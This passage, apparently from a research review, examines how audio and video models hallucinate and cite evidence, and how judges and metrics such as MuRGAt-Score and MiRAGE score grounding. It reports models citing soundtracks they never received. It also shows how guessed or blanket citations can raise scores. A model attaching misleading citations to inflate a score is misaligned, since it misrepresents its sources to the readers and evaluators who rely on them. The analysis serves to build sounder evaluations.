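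A transcript can lose information even when every word is right. If someone says "well done" in a mocking tone, the transcript may read as praise. If the transcript doesn't separate two speakers, a judge can't tell from it which one made a promise.

A judge with the recording can hear all of this, but it may also mishear words, and it can report a sound that isn't there because the claim suggests it. The Afrispeech results don't show how often either method misses sarcasm or confuses two speakers. A sensible approach would be to check claims about wording against a transcript, and claims about tone, music or background noise against the recording. A claim such as "the speaker apologised sarcastically" would need both.

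### Invented sounds

Models that process audio directly are often least reliable on the parts of a recording that a transcript leaves out. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) asked ten audio models 12,000 misleading questions about 3,000 clips. One question asked how many times a cat meows in a recording that contains only a doorbell. A model could pass by correcting the question or saying it could not tell.

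Half the questions concerned the clip itself, and the table gives the share of answers to them that contained an unsupported claim.

| Model | Speech | Environmental sound | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 62.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 37.2% | 50.6% | 56.8% |

All ten models failed on more than half of these questions about environmental sound and music. Gemini failed much less often on speech, which makes sense because a false premise about the words is easy to compare with what the speaker said. When questions that required outside knowledge are included, Gemini failed 36.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 36.1%.

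These rates don't predict how often the models make mistakes on ordinary questions, because the benchmark is designed to mislead them. Its automatic judge is also given a written description of each clip instead of the sound. For clips of the mridangam, a South Indian drum, the description lists only the type of stroke and the tonic, the drum's reference pitch, so the judge could mark a correct remark about tempo as unsupported. Soi and colleagues report that this judge agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers, which makes a large overall error unlikely, but the exact rates for music are less certain.

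Scoring can exaggerate how often models hallucinate. The earlier benchmark *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included a category called "invalid noise", with questions about what a speaker says when the recording provides no basis for an answer. Ten of the 11 models scored below 10% in this category. Soi and colleagues found that the benchmark's scoring produced much higher hallucination rates than human annotators did, partly because it could penalise a model for admitting uncertainty.

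Other HalluAudio results look more like failures of scoring or format than of hearing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0% when asked which of two spoken words was louder, although random guessing should score about 50%. It may have refused to answer or replied in a format the software did not accept.

#### Audio models as judges

*BRACE* (2025) tests models on captions of recordings, including how well they handle hallucinated content. On that part of the benchmark, GPT-4o-Audio-Preview scored 96.4 and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct scored 59.5. The best contrastive model scored 88.3, higher than every generative model compared except GPT-4o-Audio-Preview. A small model that only measures similarity can therefore be useful for judging sound captions, although the Afrispeech results make it a poor choice for spoken claims.

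GPT-4o-Audio-Preview's high score is compatible with the many sounds that models invented on MISHAP-Bench, since checking a finished caption is easier than answering a misleading question. The two benchmarks tested different models, so they don't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash would judge claims well when it gets those same claims wrong in its own answers.

### Audio citations from models without audio

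A model may invent a citation to sound, even one with a plausible timestamp. Wan and colleagues tested Molmo2 and two versions of Qwen3-VL, which could process pictures and text but not audio. All three models still cited the soundtrack. When the models had to cite evidence as they answered, the highest share of citations to audio was 31.6% (185 of 586 checked citations), from Qwen3-VL-Thinking on Video-MMMU, a set of questions about educational videos. When Molmo2 added citations after answering, the share reached 36.2%.

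Many of these citations passed the check. On WorldSense, a set of questions about everyday videos, audio citations from Qwen3-VL-Instruct, which has no audio input, had a precision of 58.5%, compared with 58.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, which can process sound. The Qwen result covers only 58 citations, so the two models could differ by several points in either direction.

This can happen even when the judge makes no mistake. If subtitles show someone's words, a model can read them and cite the matching moment in the soundtrack, where the judge will also find the words. The citation is useful to a person checking the claim, but it misrepresents where the model got the information. A judge that compares only the claim and the cited segment cannot detect this.

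Models that could process sound also had more trouble with audio citations than with visual ones. Audio citations had lower precision in 31 of 32 comparisons across all eight models. For Gemini 3 Pro on Video-MMMU, precision was 72.8% for visual citations and 41.5% for audio. The judge may have rejected some audio citations that were accurate but unnecessary, for example when a lecturer reads out an equation already on the slide. It may have rejected others because it had difficulty with sound itself.

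Audio citations are easier to handle when the model received no audio. Because the model's inputs are known, the checker can flag all of these citations before sending anything to a judge.

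## Missing evidence and contradiction

Suppose two models answer a question about a video of a factory tour, and their answers, A and B, each contain ten atomic facts. The video supports seven facts in each answer. It has no evidence on the other three in A: the plant opened in 1998, the main machine came from Germany, and the guide has worked there for ten years. It refutes the other three in B: the machine is red (it is blue), 60 people work at the plant (the guide says 40), and the guide has no helmet on (she is wearing one).

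| Answer | Supported | Missing evidence | Contradicted | Yes-or-no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% |
| B | 7 | 0 | 3 | 70% |

A check that scores answers only on whether the video supports each fact gives both answers 70%. But A's three extra facts may all be true, while the video contradicts three of B's facts.

### How current checks draw the line

In MuRGAt, "no" covers both missing and contradictory evidence. Wan and colleagues also mention unrelated evidence in the instruction for the structured form and ambiguous evidence in the reasoning-first instruction. Their standard judge uses the plain question, so its output doesn't show the reason for a "no".

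A percentage score can also merge missing evidence with contradiction. On the scale that Martin and colleagues use with CLUE, 0% means that the recording either is unrelated to the claim or contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues gave their human annotators the same rule. They define the task so that a generally plausible claim still gets a low probability if the evidence doesn't support it.

These numbers therefore differ from ordinary probabilities. Either the plant opened before 2000 or it opened in 2000 or later, so the probabilities of those two claims should add up to 100%. But if the video never mentions the date, both claims should score near 0% under the instructions. A low CLUE score means the evidence for a claim is weak, but the claim may still be true.

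The scale also changes with the medium. A claim about a video gets 0–20% if the footage shows only a related object or setting, while a claim about a text gets 40–60% if the passage covers the subject but neither confirms nor denies the claim. The opening date could score 10% against the factory video and 55% against a transcript of the tour. Martin and colleagues use 50% as the threshold for support, so a fact with no evidence for or against it could pass when the source is text.

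A yes-or-no judge could still distinguish contradiction from missing evidence if the checker ran it twice, first on the fact and then on its opposite. A recording contradicts a fact when it supports the opposite. The factory video supports "the machine is not red", so it contradicts "the machine is red". It supports neither "the plant opened in 1998" nor "the plant did not open in 1998", so the evidence is missing. Only facts that fail the first check need the second, which adds three calls per answer. However, many of these opposites are claims of absence, which are harder to check.

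The choice of test data can also hide how a judge handles missing evidence. Martin and colleagues took the supported and contradicted statements about Clotho recordings from Audio Entailment but left out the neutral ones. A good result on Clotho therefore reveals little about how a judge treats claims that a recording doesn't address, which several audio models handled badly in the tests on African-accented speech. For video, Martin and colleagues used claims that no part of the footage supported, most of which probably lack evidence rather than contradict the footage.

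### One label or two

The argument for merging the labels is that a citation is meant to show readers where the proof is. If they find no proof there, the citation has failed, whatever the reason. Martin and colleagues applied this standard when people compared generated articles with human-written ones. Annotators marked a claim as supported only if they could point to sentences that left no doubt about it. Contradictions, omissions and ambiguous wording all counted as failures.

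Merging the two categories also removes an incentive to add details that nobody can refute. If only contradictions lowered a model's score, it could fill its answer with opening dates and countries of origin that are not in the video without being penalized.

The argument for separating the labels is that the errors have different causes and need different repairs. The extra facts in answer A may come from the model's training, from another video or from a search that returned the wrong source. The developer could look for a better source, widen the cited span or remove the facts. The errors in answer B suggest that the model misheard the guide or confused two objects, and the video already contains the evidence to correct them.

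It is less clear which error does more harm. A contradicted fact is false if the recording is accurate, while a fact without evidence may be true. But Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello argue that invented details are especially hard for users to notice, because an exact percentage or a name makes a claim sound more authoritative. Invented details also take longer to rule out, because a viewer can confirm a contradiction by finding one moment in the video but must watch all of it to establish that a detail never appears.

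A checker can combine the two approaches by counting both cases as failed citations and recording which one occurred, so that the developer knows what to repair.

### Why recordings blur the line

A camera shows only part of a scene. If the whole conveyor belt is in view and empty, the frame contradicts "a box is on the belt", but it can't rule out "a second machine stands behind the camera".

Wan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes combined several shots into a layout that no single frame showed, an error they call spatial hallucination. In one example, it described two men sitting at a table with microphones. Gemini 2.5 Flash described only a man in a white T-shirt speaking into a microphone, and scored much higher. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's details could still be visible in another shot, in which case the cited frame lacks evidence for them but doesn't contradict them.

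Cutting a span short can change the verdict in either direction. Suppose the guide says, "We employ sixty, sorry, forty people." A span that ends at "sixty" supports the claim that the plant employs 60 people, but the full sentence contradicts it. A span that ends before either number contains no evidence.

Annotators also have to decide how much outside knowledge to use when judging plausible inferences. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello let their judges count someone walking in the woods as hiking, but told them not to fill in a missing colour or number. Zhang and colleagues let annotators look up background information, as long as it didn't settle the claim directly. For videos of Hurricane Irma, they could consult a map of the Caribbean but not a map of the storm's path. For Georgia's 2022 Senate election, they could look up when US elections take place, but not whether Georgia uses a two-round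 system.

In the comparison of written articles, Martin and colleagues didn't allow any outside knowledge. Such rules can change a verdict. If a video shows a storm approaching an unlabelled island, an annotator who can consult a map may find support for "the storm is heading for Cuba", but would otherwise have to mark the evidence as missing.

#### Claims of absence

A claim that something never happens reverses what a short segment can prove.

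| Claim about the recording | What a short segment can establish | What the whole recording can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The guide mentions the ticket price | That the claim is true | That it is true or false |
| The guide never mentions the ticket price | That the claim is false | That it is true or false |

In MuRGAt, a model that makes the second claim therefore has to cite a span long enough to prove it, which may be the whole recording. One frame can support a narrower claim, such as "the guide is not wearing gloves", if both of her hands are visible.

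Splitting an answer into facts can make a claim that something is absent impossible to prove. MuRGAt's splitter removes phrases such as "the video shows", so "the video does not show any fire exits" could become "there are no fire exits". A full search of the video could support the original claim but not the shortened one, because there may be exits that the camera didn't film.

Statements that the sources contain no information on a point also differ from the claims that Martin and colleagues' judges were trained to assess. ARGUE, an earlier framework for text reports, handles some of these statements with a list of questions prepared in advance. If an answer says that the sources don't settle a question, the checker can consult the list, but only if someone thought to include that question.

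### Wrong neutral labels in SNLI-VE

Datasets can also label evidence as missing when the image shows it. This happened in SNLI-VE, which replaced captions with photographs but kept the labels based on the captions. If a caption mentions only a man on a bicycle, "the man is wearing a helmet" is labeled neutral, even though the photograph will usually show whether he is wearing one.

Almost all mistakes of this kind were in the neutral class. According to *e-ViL*, the reported error rates for supported and contradicted pairs were below 1%. The estimate that about 31% of neutral labels were wrong comes from two random samples, one of 171 pairs and one of 150 that Do and colleagues checked themselves.

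However, when annotators relabelled the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, they changed 39% of the labels. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since two samples with 321 pairs in total should usually give a rate within about five points of the true one. The annotators may have been more willing to treat a photograph as conclusive.

The researchers corrected the training set automatically. Each photograph comes with five captions, and a text entailment model compared the statement with all of them. If the combined scores showed with high confidence that the statement was not neutral, the researchers removed the pair. In the helmet example, another caption might mention the helmet and expose the error, but the filter would miss it if all five captions left out the visible helmet.

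*AlignVE* (2022) reports that the corrected dataset has 430,796 pairs, about three-quarters of the original. The three labels were equally common in the original, but neutral is now the rarest (*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, 2025).

*AlignVE* points out that BUTD, an older model that Do and colleagues tested, was less accurate on the corrected test set. This doesn't mean the new labels are worse, because a model trained on the old labels would have learned to answer "neutral" in some cases where the photograph settles the question. The corrected test would count those answers as errors.

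### The audit of Gemini's video search

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit used finer labels for why a citation failed. They put 1,000 medical, 109 economic and 1,000 general-knowledge questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for claims supported by YouTube videos. After they removed claims that were shorter than 60 characters or cited more than one video, 11,943 claims remained (7,084 medical, 779 economic and 4,080 general).

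The three judges were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2. They received the video's text and upload date, along with the text around the claim, which they could use only to work out what words such as "it" referred to. Their instructions were to trust the transcript if it conflicted with the title. Instructions that didn't rank the sources gave consistent results. Each judge had to choose one of seven labels.

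| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The claim is a valid summary, inference or extract |
| Contradicted | The claim conflicts with the text |
| Overstated | The claim exaggerates certainty or scope, for example by changing "some" to "all" |
| Understated | The claim plays down what the text conveys |
| Unverifiable | The claim adds a specific detail that none of the text contains |
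| Temporal mismatch | The claim refers to events after the upload date |
| Emotion distortion | The claim misreads sarcasm, irony or tone |

Some of these labels describe how a claim differs from its source, not whether the source refutes it. If a speaker says that some patients recover, the claim that all patients recover is overstated. Under the three-way scheme, the evidence for it is missing, because the speaker hasn't said what happens to the others. If the speaker adds that a few patients die, the same claim is both overstated and contradicted, but the judge can choose only one label. Many claims also contain more than one atomic fact, and these facts can fail for different reasons.

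#### How often claims failed

Across the three subject areas, Gemini 3 Flash marked 3.8% to 6.0% of claims as unsupported, Grok 3.7% to 6.5%, and GPT-5.2 12.2% to 18.7%. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report error types as shares of the unsupported claims, so multiplying those shares by the unsupported rates gives the number of errors of each type per 100 general-knowledge claims.

| Label | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
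|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Unverifiable | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Overstated | 0.4 | 0.7 | 11.3 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **All unsupported** | **6.0** | **6.5** | **18.7** |

The judges found similar numbers of contradictions and unverifiable details, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's extra failures are overstated claims. Contradictions were even rarer in medical claims, at about 0.3% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Grok.

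Emotion distortion does not appear in the published results for any judge, and the other labels account for all the unsupported claims. This isn't surprising, since a transcript rarely shows that a speaker is being sarcastic.

#### Human checks

In 87.7% of cases, all three judges agreed on whether a claim was supported. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok agreed more than 96% of the time. To test the judges against people, two annotators first labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. They then labelled more claims separately, with each sample balanced according to Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts.

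| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 90.1% | 94.1% |

By the annotators' standards, GPT-5.2 tended to be too strict and Grok too lenient. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that annotator 1 considered supported. Grok rejected only six such claims, but accepted 14 that the same annotator considered unsupported.

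These figures cover only the division between supported and unsupported claims. They don't show whether a judge chose the right reason for a failure.

#### Disagreement about the reason

The audit includes five examples of failed claims, and the three judges chose the same label for only one of them.

| What the speaker says | What Gemini claimed | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
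| A faulty gene, inherited or acquired, causes about 40% of cases of retinoblastoma, an eye cancer | A mutation inherited from a parent causes about 40% | Overstated | Unverifiable | Overstated |
| The West accuses Tajikistan of authoritarianism | The West accused Turkmenistan of it | Contradicted | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
| After leaving Apple, Sabeer Bhatia met Jack Smith at Firepower Systems | The two had already been colleagues at Apple | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
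| About 19% of autistic people in a study belonged to one subtype | About 14% did | Unsupported | Unverifiable | Overstated |
| In a genetic condition, nail changes become less frequent with each finger after the thumb | They become less severe | Overstated | Supported | Unverifiable |

The autism claim should have been easy to label a contradiction, since it gives 14% and the speaker gives 19%, but no judge used that label. GPT-5.2 called the claim overstated even though 14 is less than 19. Gemini 3 Flash answered "unsupported", which is not one of the seven labels.

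The retinoblastoma claim is arguably a contradiction too. If some of the 40% acquired the faulty gene, fewer than 40% can have inherited it. In the Turkmenistan case, GPT-5.2 disagreed with the other judges but was probably right. A remark about Tajikistan doesn't show that the West never accused Turkmenistan, so the evidence is missing.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't measure how often judges pick the wrong label, but they do suggest that some contradictions ended up in other categories. The unverifiable category may also be too large because the judges couldn't see the screen; some claims passed when one judge received the video.

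The broader finding that contradictions are a minority of unsupported claims is more secure. Depending on the judge and subject area, contradictions would have to be about 2.6 to 12 times as common as reported to make up half.

#### Which claims failed

The audit also found that failure was most strongly associated with claims that used different words from the source or differed from the transcript in meaning. With other features of the claim held equal, the odds of failure were about 5 to 21 times lower when all of its noun phrases appeared in the video's text than when none did. Longer claims failed more often.

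These features are better suited to finding invented details than contradictions. The claim about 14% could repeat nearly every word of the transcript and still have the wrong number. The analysis combined all types of failure, and most failures were overstated or unverifiable claims, so the results mainly reflect those.

### Judges that can answer "insufficient information"

Adding an option for missing evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Martin and colleagues adapted RAGAS, an older method for evaluating text, to video. A model had to extract material relevant to a question, or reply "Insufficient Information" if it found none. It gave that reply for many videos in which people had found relevant claims. Martin and colleagues think the model struggled to draw high-level inferences from the footage.

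The system in *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) checks claims that combine text and images against evidence from the web, and labels each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. In a test without the component that searches for images using both the claim's text and its pictures, the system's judge labeled 69 claims "not enough evidence", although only six claims in the dataset had that label. Overall accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.1%.

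At least 63 of those 69 verdicts were wrong according to the dataset, but they may have been correct given the evidence the judge had. The dataset's labels depend on what human researchers found, while the judge had only what the weakened search returned. The quality score for the retrieved evidence fell from 0.267 to 0.090 in the same experiment. A verdict of "not enough evidence" can therefore reflect a problem with either the answer or the search, and a checker should search again before it concludes that the answer is at fault.

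With the full search, the judges tended to use the label too rarely.

| Model that gave the verdicts | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy on refuted claims | Accuracy on claims without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.1% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters, with extra training | 71.1% | 74% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 75.0% | 78% | 0% |

The last column covers only six claims, of which Gemini 3 Pro got one right and the larger Qwen model got two. That is too few to show which model handles missing evidence best. Overall accuracy also depends little on this label. The smallest model got none of the six right, yet it had higher overall accuracy than the larger Qwen model.

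The dataset and the instructions both favour refutation. Refuted claims make up 95.3% of the training examples, and Upravitelev and colleagues gave the judge a list of possible reasons to refute a claim. In a test with the larger Qwen model, that list raised overall accuracy from 66.5% to 71.1%, but it may also have encouraged the judges to treat missing evidence as refutation. A fair test of a three-way judge needs many more neutral claims and a separate result for each label.

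### Errors and omissions in FACTS Multimodal

Google's FACTS Multimodal benchmark separates contradictions from information missing from the answer. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), it tests whether a model's claims about an image are correct and whether its answer is comprehensive enough to help the user. Its 711 public and 811 private questions cover tasks such as describing a scene in detail, reading a chart and recognising objects.

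An omission is different from missing evidence. If a user asks what a chart shows and the answer leaves out the main trend, that is an omission. If the answer adds that the company behind the chart was founded in 1998, the picture may contain no evidence for that fact. The same answer can have both problems, and neither is a contradiction.

In FACTS Multimodal, models also need to combine what they see with knowledge from training. A question about a photograph of a train might require the year that type of train entered service, which the photograph doesn't show. A citation check would be right to reject the photograph as evidence for the year, but the year could still be part of a good answer in this benchmark. Counting every claim the image doesn't support as an error would therefore penalise models for using knowledge they need.

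## From verdicts to scores, and how the scores compare with human judgment

A scoring formula turns the judge's verdicts on each answer into a percentage, and researchers compare models by their average percentages. The formula determines which mistakes lower the score, so two checks with different formulas can give the same answer very different scores even when their verdicts are identical.

### Precision, recall, coverage and MuRGAt-Score

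Wan and colleagues calculate these quantities for an answer:

- **Citation recall** = facts that their cited segments together fully support ÷ all facts taken from cited sentences
- **Citation precision** = pairings of a fact and a cited segment in which the segment contributes ÷ all such pairings
- **Attribution F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- **Coverage** = checkable sentences with at least one citation ÷ all checkable sentences
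- **MuRGAt-Score** = coverage × attribution F1

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. With a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, F1 is 18%, while an ordinary average would be 55%.

In the example about repulsive forces, recall is 1.0 and precision is 0.75, so F1 is 1.5 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.86. The only checkable sentence has a citation, so coverage is 1.0 and the MuRGAt-Score is also about 0.86.

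A longer answer shows how the parts interact. Suppose the model follows that sentence with four others.

| Sentence | Citation | Facts supported | Pairings that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video defines the convention that repulsive forces are positive | Audio and one frame | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| The slide shows two charges and labels the gap between them "r" | A frame that shows the charges but no label | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
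| The lecturer says that the force weakens with distance | Audio from the wrong moment | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| The curve slopes downward | None | – | – |
| Therefore, option C is incorrect | None needed | – | – |
| **Total** | **3 of 4 checkable sentences** | **3 of 5** | **4 of 7** |

Recall is 60%, precision is 57% and F1 is 59%. Coverage is 75%, so the MuRGAt-Score is 44%.

If the model had left the third sentence uncited, F1 would rise to 71%, but coverage would fall to 50% and the score to 35%. The citation to the wrong moment is therefore worth about nine points more than no citation. A simpler case shows why. Suppose an answer has V checkable sentences with one fact each, the model attaches one citation to k of them, and s of those citations support their fact. Precision and recall are both s/k, so

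MuRGAt-Score = (k/V) × (s/k) = s/V.

The number of citations cancels out, so a model loses nothing by attaching a guess to every sentence it would otherwise leave uncited. Readers may well prefer no citation to a wrong one, which wastes their time and makes a claim look better supported than it is. Precision and recall reveal this guessing, so they are worth reporting alongside the total.

### What InfoF1 and CiteF1 add

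An answer that makes one trivial statement and cites it properly gets a MuRGAt-Score of 100%, because the formula doesn't penalise omissions. The MiRAGE framework of Martin and colleagues does, by comparing the answer with a reference list of facts that people consider worth reporting. It has four measures:

- **InfoP** is the share of the answer's facts that the relevant sources support, whether or not the answer cites those sources.
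- **InfoR** is the share of the reference facts that appear in the answer.
- **CiteP** is the share of the answer's facts that their own cited sources support.
- **CiteR** is the share of the reference facts that appear in a sentence citing a source that really contains them.

InfoF1 combines the first two measures and CiteF1 the last two, using the same formula as attribution F1. If the judge returns probabilities, the calculation can sum them instead of counting facts.

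Suppose an answer about a fire draws on two videos, A and B.

| Fact | In the answer, citing | On the reference list | Videos that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire began at night | A | Yes | A |
| Two crews responded | A | Yes | B |
| The roof collapsed | B | Yes | B |
| A bystander filmed from a bridge | B | No | B |
| Smoke closed a nearby road | Not in the answer | Yes | A |
| The building was a warehouse | Not in the answer | Yes | A and B |

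All four facts in the answer are in the videos, so InfoP is 100%. The answer includes three of the five reference facts, so InfoR is 60% and InfoF1 is 75%. The citation for the two crews points to the wrong video, which lowers CiteP to 75%. Only the night-time start and the roof count towards CiteR, so CiteR is 40% and CiteF1 is 52%. If the checker used the reference list instead of the videos, InfoP would fall to 75%, because the list leaves out the bystander.

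Despite its name, CiteP in MiRAGE measures almost the same thing as citation *recall* in MuRGAt, and MiRAGE has no equivalent of MuRGAt's citation precision. The automatic version of CiteP keeps the highest score among the cited sources, so an irrelevant extra citation can't lower the score, and a model could raise its score by citing every video for every sentence.

Martin and colleagues also describe versions that give more weight to important facts or better sources, which could limit the effect of trivial facts. But their formula divides by the number of facts, so a perfect answer scores 100% only if the weights average 1.

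### Scoring facts or whole sentences

Scores for whole sentences depend heavily on how many facts each sentence contains. Suppose the evidence supports 90% of a model's facts, the errors are independent, and a sentence passes only if all its facts are supported. Then 90% of sentences pass if each contains one fact, but only 66% (0.9⁴) pass if each contains four, although the model is equally accurate.

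Partial credit softens this effect. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, scored text answers from a contest for systems that write from retrieved passages. A sentence earned 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. In their example, one passage partly supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation. Weighted precision is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5, because recall also counts the uncited sentence. But a sentence with one supported fact out of four gets the same half point as a sentence with three.

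Tests against human judgment favour scoring single facts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the results also depend on the choice of judge. Martin and colleagues compared CiteP with ARGUE's sentence-level measure on RAGTIME, a collection of machine-written text reports. Using Kendall's tau on a scale from −100 to 100, CiteP's agreement with human rankings of the systems was 79.2 and ARGUE's was 66.3. CiteP agreed more closely even though the human annotators had judged whole sentences. When CLUE replaced Qwen3.5 as the judge, however, CiteP's agreement fell to 71.3, a drop more than half as large as the gap between the two methods.

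### Comparing MuRGAt-Score with human scores

Wan and colleagues tested their metric on 80 responses from four models to 20 questions. Human annotators scored the same responses by following the same steps. The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro score responses without splitting them into facts. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

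| Quantity | MuRGAt's automatic check | Gemini 3 Pro scores each sentence | Gemini 3 Pro gives the whole response one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Citation precision | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Citation recall | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| MuRGAt-Score | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

Much of the 0.86 probably comes from coverage. Once a model has identified the checkable sentences, a program can measure coverage without looking at the media, by counting how many of those sentences have citations. Precision and recall, which require seeing and hearing the evidence, match human judgments much less closely.

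A rough calculation suggests how much coverage contributes. If coverage and attribution vary independently, the correlation for the total is approximately an average of the two separate correlations, weighted by how much each part contributes to the variation in the score. Taking 0.97 for coverage and 0.62 for attribution, coverage would need a weight of about 69% to produce the published total:

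0.69 × 0.97 + 0.31 × 0.62 ≈ 0.86.

The two parts may not be independent, so this is only an estimate. A direct test would correlate coverage alone with the human MuRGAt-Score, or compare responses with similar coverage, but Wan and colleagues report neither.

The total therefore doesn't always show why one model outscores another. On a set of questions about educational videos, Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro by 15 points, although its attribution F1 was about three points lower, because it cited evidence for 88.2% of its checkable sentences, compared with 63.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

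The advantage of splitting responses into facts is also uncertain. For recall, splitting raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.59, but with 80 responses the plausible range for the higher figure is about 0.43 to 0.72. The larger improvement in coverage has little to do with atomic facts, since coverage counts sentences.

#### How stable the result is

Wan and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 80 responses to estimate the uncertainty in the overall result. Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each question has four responses, which share its difficulties.

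Using Gemini 3 Pro for every step gave a Pearson correlation of 0.88, and using GPT-5.2 to filter and split the sentences gave 0.76. The standard version also ranked the four models in the same order as the human annotators did. This result is encouraging but limited, because a random ranking of four models would match theirs one time in 24.

The version with GPT ranked the models less well, with a tau of 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wan and colleagues say it reversed the top two models, but reversing only that pair among the four models would give a tau of 0.67, so at least one other pair must have been in the wrong order or tied.

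#### Quality of the human labels

The annotators' 86.1% agreement about support is simple agreement, which can be high by chance when one answer is common. Two people who each say "yes" 80% of the time, without looking at the evidence, would agree on 68% of cases.

In the spot check of 50 verdicts, the researchers agreed with the automatic judge 94% of the time. With so few verdicts, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%, so the check can't show whether the judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other.

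The published human scores are also inconsistent. The "Attribution" column in the paper's main table should contain F1, but its values match the recall column in the appendix. For Gemini 3 Pro on the educational videos, the main table gives 24.8, while the appendix gives an F1 of 34.7.

The precision figures are odd too, because each model has exactly the same precision on both datasets. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct has a precision of 49.1% but a recall of only 35.4% on one dataset and 14.9% on the other. Its precision and recall should be close, since only five of its 136 sentences had more than one citation, and a single citation contributes exactly when it supports the fact. Precision may combine both datasets, while recall may count uncited facts as failures. If so, multiplying by coverage penalises the same missing citations twice.

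The totals don't equal the printed coverage multiplied by the printed F1 either, probably because the researchers scored each response before averaging. If one response has 100% coverage and an F1 of 80%, and another has no citations and gets zero for both, their average score is 40%. Multiplying their average coverage (50%) by their average F1 (40%) would give 20%.

### Comparing MiRAGE with human judgments

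Martin and colleagues tested MiRAGE on RAGTIME and on WikiVideo and WikiVideo-25, two collections of articles that systems wrote from videos. The table gives Kendall's tau for the version that used Qwen3.5 as the judge.

| Dataset | What people judged | MiRAGE measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTIME | Coverage of key information | InfoR | 77.7 |
| RAGTIME | Citation support | CiteP | 79.2 |
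| WikiVideo | Whether the videos support the facts | InfoP, using the videos | 73.3 |
| WikiVideo | Whether the videos support the facts | CiteP, using the videos | 26.7 |
| WikiVideo | Overall quality | InfoR | 66.6 |
| WikiVideo-25 | Overall quality | InfoP, using the reference | 16.1 |
| WikiVideo-25 | Overall quality | InfoP, using the videos | 5.0 |
| WikiVideo-25 | Overall quality | InfoR | −19.9 |
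| WikiVideo-25 | Overall quality | CiteP, using the videos | −33.1 |

The results for text are strong. For video, the main evidence that MiRAGE is good at measuring support is the 73.3 for InfoP. The WikiVideo test includes only three system versions, so each topic has just three pairs to rank. The published values appear to be averages over the ten topics. If so, random rankings would usually produce a tau between about −40 and 40.

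The 73.3 is well outside that range, but the 26.7 for citations is not. The comparison may also have been easy, because one of the three versions generated its articles without any videos and added citations afterwards. Replacing Qwen3.5 with CLUE as the judge lowered the 73.3 to 20.0 and the 26.7 to −6.7.

On overall quality, MiRAGE did no better than BERTScore, an older method that measures how similar a text is to a reference. BERTScore reached 69.2 on WikiVideo without checking any videos. On WikiVideo-25, none of the measures agreed well with people. InfoP scored 5.0 there, which is close to no relationship, though Martin and colleagues emphasise that it remained positive. Individual annotators' results ranged from −18.3 to 18.3 when the judge used the videos.

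The human ratings for WikiVideo-25 covered only overall quality, so the poor results on this dataset are not evidence either way about whether MiRAGE correctly judged if the videos supported the facts.

#### Why quality ratings miss unsupported facts

Human ratings of quality are a poor substitute for checking the evidence. On WikiVideo, Martin and colleagues compared three kinds of human judgment, all made without a model judge: ratings of an article's quality, comparisons of its facts with a human-written reference, and checks of its facts against the videos. The reference comparisons agreed well with the quality ratings, at 65.7. The video checks agreed with them at only 11.9 on average, and the agreement was negative for one of the three raters.

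The raters' instructions help explain this. Quality raters rated each article from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness, coherence, relevance and fluency. They judged factuality against the reference and weren't asked to check the videos, so a fluent article that resembled the reference could get a high rating even if the videos didn't support its details. With only three systems, the true relationship could still be moderately positive, but the ratings clearly measure something other than whether the videos support the article.

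A claim that a metric "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans and what they were judging. In an example from text summarization in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), one model's scores for 1,600 summaries had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries.

### How judge errors distort a score

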